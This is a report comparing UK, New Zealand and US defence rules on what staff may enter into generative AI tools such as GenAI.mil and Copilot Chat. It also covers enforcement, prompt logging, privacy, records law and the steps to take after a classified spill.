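The ban is easy to remember, but the policy doesn't define "MOD information". A speech published on the government's website is arguably still MOD information. Taken literally, the ban would also stop an official from typing the name of a military exercise into Google. Staff presumably don't take it literally, so they have to decide for themselves what it covers.

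The UK Government's (2025) AI Playbook for all departments gives a more usable test. Officials must not enter official information into a public AI application "unless it has been published or is cleared for publication", which settles the question of the speech. Maria Eagle, then a defence minister, described the Playbook differently to Parliament. In *Ministry of Defence*, Eagle (2025) said it allows only "corporately assured" generative AI tools to process government information. Officials can't apply that phrase without a list of assured tools, which her answer did not include.

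### Two New Zealand rule books

The New Zealand Ministry of Defence is a civilian agency that handles policy and major purchases. The separate New Zealand Defence Force includes the armed services and runs the ministry's computers. The ministry's *Response to Your Official Information Act Request* (2025) contains its April 2025 rules. Staff needed a deputy secretary's agreement before they put any ministry information into a generative AI tool, and again before they used the answer in their work. They could not sign in with a defence email address or open the tools on standard defence devices. The ministry would provide separate machines for trials.

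It also told staff to keep information out of AI tools if the ministry would withhold it under the Official Information Act. This test is better than a rule based on markings because it also works for unmarked papers.

A deputy secretary can supervise a few trials this way, but not every summary that staff want. The rules were already out of date when the ministry released them on 31 October 2025. The covering letter said that staff could now use Microsoft Copilot Chat and that the ministry was updating the policy. But Copilot Chat runs on standard devices, where the policy banned generative AI, so an employee who used it as the letter allowed would break the policy.

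The New Zealand Defence Force (2025) gave its personnel simpler instructions. Copilot Chat is the only AI tool it has approved for everyone. They may use it for information up to RESTRICTED, the country's lowest national security classification, and must not upload a document if they are unsure of its classification. Anyone who wants to use another tool for official business needs approval from the chief information security officer and endorsement from the chief data officer, both requested through a form. The ministry's written rules still barred RESTRICTED material from AI tools, while the Defence Force's allowed it in Copilot Chat on the same network.

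### The changing rules for GenAI.mil

The American rules for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own platform, have changed within a year. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026), a message of 21 January, allowed all Marines, civilian staff and contractors to use GenAI.mil on government equipment. They could enter controlled unclassified information (CUI), but not personal data, protected health information or anything classified. ExecutiveGov reported that a Navy memo set the same limits.

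The message kept the conflict that GenAI.mil had at its launch, because CUI often includes personal data. For example, a fuel memo marked CUI would meet the first half of the Marine rule, but a sergeant's name and mobile number at the bottom would break the second half.

A help site for Marine administrators now gives a different answer. According to the Semper Admin Portal's *GenAI.mil Enterprise Platform*, the platform received authorisation on 29 November 2026 to process 36 categories of personal data, including Social Security numbers, passport details and biometrics. Protected health information is still banned, but "medical information" is one of the 36 categories, so it is unclear which rule applies when a Marine wants to mention a colleague's knee injury.

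The new list is also in tension with the U.S. Marine Corps' *Announcement of Enterprise Artificial Intelligence, Data, and Software Information Resource Manual* (2026), a July message that requires a privacy assessment and approval for each specific use of personal or health data, whatever the platform's accreditation. A Marine may therefore lack permission to enter a Social Security number into GenAI.mil even though the platform is cleared to hold it.

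The Semper Admin Portal is a second-hand source and is sometimes wrong. Its *CamoGPT and Other Approved AI Tools*, for example, describes the Army's chatbot as specific to the Marine Corps. Until the Marine Corps publishes the authorisation itself, Marines would do best to remove any personal details the task doesn't need and ask whether they may enter the rest.

The platform is a good place to state the current rule. *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* (Lopez, 2025) describes a green banner at the top of GenAI.mil that reminds users what they may share. The department can change a banner the day a rule changes, whereas messages stating the old rule stay in people's inboxes.

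A rule for all US agencies is harder to read. The Information Security Oversight Office at the National Archives (ISOO, 2026) prohibits staff from entering CUI or classified information into AI systems that are "Internet-enabled", connected to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or "otherwise connected" to environments without the right accreditation or protection. If the phrase about accreditation and protection applies to all three kinds of system, the notice is consistent with the Pentagon's rules. If it applies only to the last, the notice would ban CUI from GenAI.mil, where Gemini searches the web. The first reading is almost certainly right, because ISOO also describes systems that take in public information without letting the user's text out, but employees shouldn't have to work that out from the grammar.

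### The clauses side by side

| | UK Ministry of Defence | New Zealand Ministry of Defence, trial rules | New Zealand Defence Force | U.S. Marine Corps, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted tools | Those the ministry provides or authorises | Tools in an approved trial | Copilot Chat | GenAI.mil, and other systems that meet government requirements |
| Permitted information | No "MOD information" in public tools | Nothing sensitive or classified, and nothing the ministry would withhold from the public | Up to RESTRICTED | CUI, but no personal, health or classified data |
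| Accounts and devices | Devices the ministry manages or approves | Separate devices; no defence email address | Work account on a Defence Force device | Government equipment |
| Checking answers | No AI clause | "Reasonable" checks and a deputy secretary's approval | A person must check before sharing | The user must verify, and is accountable |
| Disclosing AI use | No AI clause | Label the text and make its source clear | Declare it in documents and briefings | No clause |
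| Banned tasks | None specific to AI | Any ministry work without approval | None, but a qualified person must check translations | None |
| Exceptions | None for public tools | Through a deputy secretary | Through the two chief officers | A command that wants its own tool needs headquarters' approval |
| Penalties | Disciplinary action or a criminal investigation | None in its list of responsibilities | None in its staff FAQ | None |

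Staff can follow the clauses on tools, devices and sign-ins, such as "Do not use your defence email address", because they need no interpretation. The lack of a penalty clause doesn't protect anyone from punishment. Tully Legal's *Generative AI at the DoW*, a law firm's advice to service members, points out that misuse of AI can be punished under existing military law, even where that law doesn't mention AI by name.

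The clauses on checking are the vaguest. Marines must "critically" evaluate an answer, and New Zealand officials had to make "reasonable" checks, but the supply officer can't tell from either word whether to read a summary once or compare it with the original. A better instruction would be to check every name, number, date and quotation against the source document. The Defence Force's duty to declare AI use is also unclear, because its guide doesn't specify whether using AI to correct spelling counts.

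These rules mostly govern what staff put into a chatbot and include very little on what they do with the answer. For example, none of the four sets of rules covers whether a supervisor may use a chatbot to rank sergeants for promotion.

### Four documents and three systems

Suppose an American officer wants summaries of a published speech, a draft contract marked CUI, a Secret annex and ten unmarked documents that together reveal a deployment.

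| Material | Public chatbot | Government version approved for CUI | Approved model on a Secret network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published speech | Yes, if the officer's service allows the site | Yes | Yes, but seldom worth the trouble |
| Draft contract marked CUI | No | Yes, without any personal data the service bars | Yes, if everyone who can open the chat may see it |
| Secret annex | No | No | Yes, on the same condition |
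| Ten unmarked documents | No | Not until a security officer has judged them together | Yes, once a security officer confirms that the set is no higher than Secret |

The speech is harmless, but the officer's prompt may reveal sensitive information. If the officer asks a public chatbot to rewrite the speech because a brigade is leaving in March, the prompt gives away more than the speech does. A British officer under JSP 740 would also have to decide whether the speech is "MOD information".

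The contract's marking rules out a public chatbot. Before using the government version, the officer still has to check the contract for personal data and for any further marking that limits who may see it. The New Zealand Defence Force is more permissive about such markings and lets its staff put papers with endorsements such as COMMERCIAL or MEDICAL into Copilot Chat, provided the classification is low enough.

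The Secret annex can go only into a model approved for the Secret network. Deleting the word "Secret" from the header or retyping the text doesn't change the classification. In January the Marine Corps listed extending GenAI.mil to more highly classified networks as a future plan. The U.S. Marine Corps' *United States Marines Corps Generative and Agentic Artificial Intelligence Workshop* refers to an earlier notice about authorised language models on both the unclassified and the Secret network, so the Corps already had other models on the Secret network.

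The ten documents are the hardest case because of aggregation. Someone who reviews them one at a time makes ten decisions but doesn't check the 45 pairs or 120 groups of three, any of which might reveal the deployment. Uploading one document a day doesn't help if the chatbot keeps the history. The officer should treat the set as Secret until a security officer has reviewed it as a whole, and shouldn't email all ten over the unclassified network to request that review.

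### How agencies enforce the rules

Network blocks stop office computers from reaching known public chatbots. Data-loss prevention software inspects the traffic that the agency still allows, as CISA's sensors did when CISA's acting head uploaded contracting files. It can easily detect the draft contract because "CUI" appears at the top of each page. It would miss the ten unmarked documents, a paragraph the officer has retyped without its marking, and possibly a screenshot. It cannot inspect traffic from a private phone on a mobile network.

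An agency can also use software that classifies prompts by their meaning instead of their markings. This may catch reworded text, but false alarms become a problem when staff send many prompts. GenAI.mil averaged about 350,000 prompts a day in its first months. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 contains a spill, and the software detects 90% of those but wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless prompts. Each day it would raise about 350 false alarms and three correct ones. Analysts would spend almost all their time on harmless prompts and might start to dismiss alerts without reading them.

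Prompt logs let investigators review earlier use after an alert. The New Zealand Defence Force tells staff that it monitors and logs every prompt and answer in Copilot Chat. Its risk assessment describes Microsoft tools that can record which files Copilot used, search conversations for keywords and keep copies of chats that users have deleted. But the reviewers relied largely on Microsoft's public documentation and advised the Defence Force to validate the auditing and security controls on its own system.

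According to the staff FAQ, Copilot Chat strips sensitive and identifying data from a query before it searches the web. But in the same assessment, the reviewers listed "unclear boundaries" for this process among the vulnerabilities. Only keywords are supposed to leave the system, though a ship's name and a port may be enough to reveal a plan.

Auditors can read a random sample of prompts to see whether staff follow the rules. A sample can reveal common habits, such as pasting in personal data, but will probably miss rare spills. If one prompt in 100,000 contains a spill, a sample of 1,000 has about a 99% chance of containing none. The UK Government also recommends logging all prompts and auditing them for prompt injection, the method behind EchoLeak.

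#### Training after the launch

Training is the only one of these measures that can affect what someone does on a private phone. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Deployment of Government Developed Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) directed all users to read the rules of behaviour in full and complete courses on privacy and cybersecurity. The courses are general, but they are required. The message, dated 17 December, also listed NIPRGPT as an approved tool, two weeks before the Air Force shut it down.

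Elsewhere, training has come after use began. *Marines mandate servicewide AI training by year's end* (Marine Corps Times, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened GenAI.mil to everyone in January 2026 and gave Marines until 31 December to complete a basic AI course, but only encouraged civilian staff to take it. On 7 December, *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel* (Graham, 2026) reported that the Pentagon was still creating "very basic" but required training, almost exactly a year after the platform first opened.

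In Small Wars Journal's *GenAI.mil* (2026), the retired Army pilot Crispin Burke argues for optional courses with rewards such as promotion points, because students sleep through many of the mandatory ones. He is probably right about learning to use a chatbot well, but his argument doesn't extend to the rules on what staff may enter, because one person who skipped the course can cause a spill. A short compulsory test using cases like the four documents would show whether staff can apply the rules.

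### Staff privacy

Prompt logs can reveal a lot about employees. A soldier might ask GenAI.mil about debt, depression or how to complain about a commander, and the log would link the question to the soldier's name. The GSA, the US government's purchasing agency, says it holds the names, work email addresses, usernames, organisations and roles of people who use its USAi chatbot platform. Users' prompts may also contain other people's personal data.

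American military staff must consent to monitoring to use the systems. The U.S. Navy treats the log-in banner and the signed user agreement as notice of communications security monitoring and consent to it. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Communicating the Release of USMC Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence* applies the ordinary monitoring rules for government systems to AI tools. Burke notes an exception for privileged communications with lawyers and clergy, but this does not cover conversations with a chatbot.

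That consent lets the agency monitor use, but the agency can still restrict log searches to a small security team, require a reason for each search and record who made it. US agencies must also assess the privacy effects of systems that collect personal data, as the Department of the Treasury did for its staff chatbot in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Impact Assessment for the Treasury ChatGPT Enterprise* (2026).

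### Prompts as public records

An agency can't simply delete its logs to protect staff, because some prompts are public records. Under US law, a federal record is broadly any information that an agency makes or receives in the course of public business and is worth keeping as evidence or for its content. A request to fix a comma would rarely qualify, but a prompt for three options on closing a base probably would, together with the answer that went to a minister or general.

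The U.S. Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management, Privacy Protection, and Freedom of Information* (2025) requires people who use AI to follow the Army's records rules. It warns that tools that speed up work can also help staff get round records, privacy and freedom of information rules "on a large scale". For example, an officer who drafts a decision in a private ChatGPT account may leave the Army with no record of how the decision was made.

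A British case shows that outsiders can obtain such records. In March 2025, the government released some of the prompts that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had entered into ChatGPT, along with its answers, to the magazine New Scientist under freedom of information law. It had refused a broader request that included his personal use, but it released the conversations he had held as a minister. The questions were harmless, including one about which podcasts he should appear on, but other officials should expect someone to ask for their work prompts too. Agencies can withhold classified or personal material only if they can find and review it.

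### What to do after a spill

An officer who realises that the Secret annex has gone into a public chatbot should take these steps in order:

1. **Stop.** The officer should enter nothing more, including a request that the chatbot forget the document. The officer's computer may now hold Secret text too, so nobody else should use it.

2. **Report the spill at once.** The UK Ministry of Defence has a Security Incident Report Form for this. The report should identify the document without repeating its contents, because quoting the annex in an ordinary email would cause a second spill. Local instructions need to be current: the Department of the Air Force (2026) recently changed how its staff report breaches of electronic personal data.

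3. **Preserve the evidence.** The officer should note the time, the account, the chatbot, the file name and whether anyone shared the chat. Security staff can then save a copy on a system approved for Secret. Deleting the conversation first may feel responsible, but it can destroy the best evidence of what left. British defence staff must not remove personal data from a work device once they know it is under investigation, or delay handing it over.

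4. **Ask the provider to delete the material.** The request should cover the conversation, separately saved files, shared links, backups and any copies that reviewers or contractors hold. The agency should send it through a security contact, since an ordinary support ticket would tell more people that the file is valuable. On a government version, the agency may be able to delete the files or destroy their encryption key itself.

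5. **Assess what was exposed.** Investigators should work out what the text reveals, who could have opened it and for how long. They should also check what else the officer entered into the same account, in case the items reveal more together.

6. **Change what can be changed.** The agency can replace passwords, call signs and delivery routes, and warn the people whose data leaked. It can't change someone's date of birth or medical history.

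A password or security key is an exception to this order. The agency should replace it as soon as someone reports the spill, because an attacker could use it while investigators are still collecting evidence.

The fourth step can't give the agency certainty. A provider can confirm that it ran a deletion command on every copy it knows about, and a contract can require a signed certificate. But the agency can't search the provider's backups, reviewers' computers or preserved court files. The provider's logs may not show that a reviewer photographed a screen or someone copied the text from a shared link. Asking the chatbot about the annex proves little, because a model can fail to reproduce text that remains in storage.

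Access logs can help investigators establish whether anyone opened the file, if the provider kept them and agrees to share them. A complete log that shows nobody opened the file is much better evidence than a deletion certificate. Without such a log, the agency has to plan as if a copy survives. If the ten documents had reached a public chatbot, the commander would have to consider changing the date or route of the deployment even after the provider confirmed deleting them.
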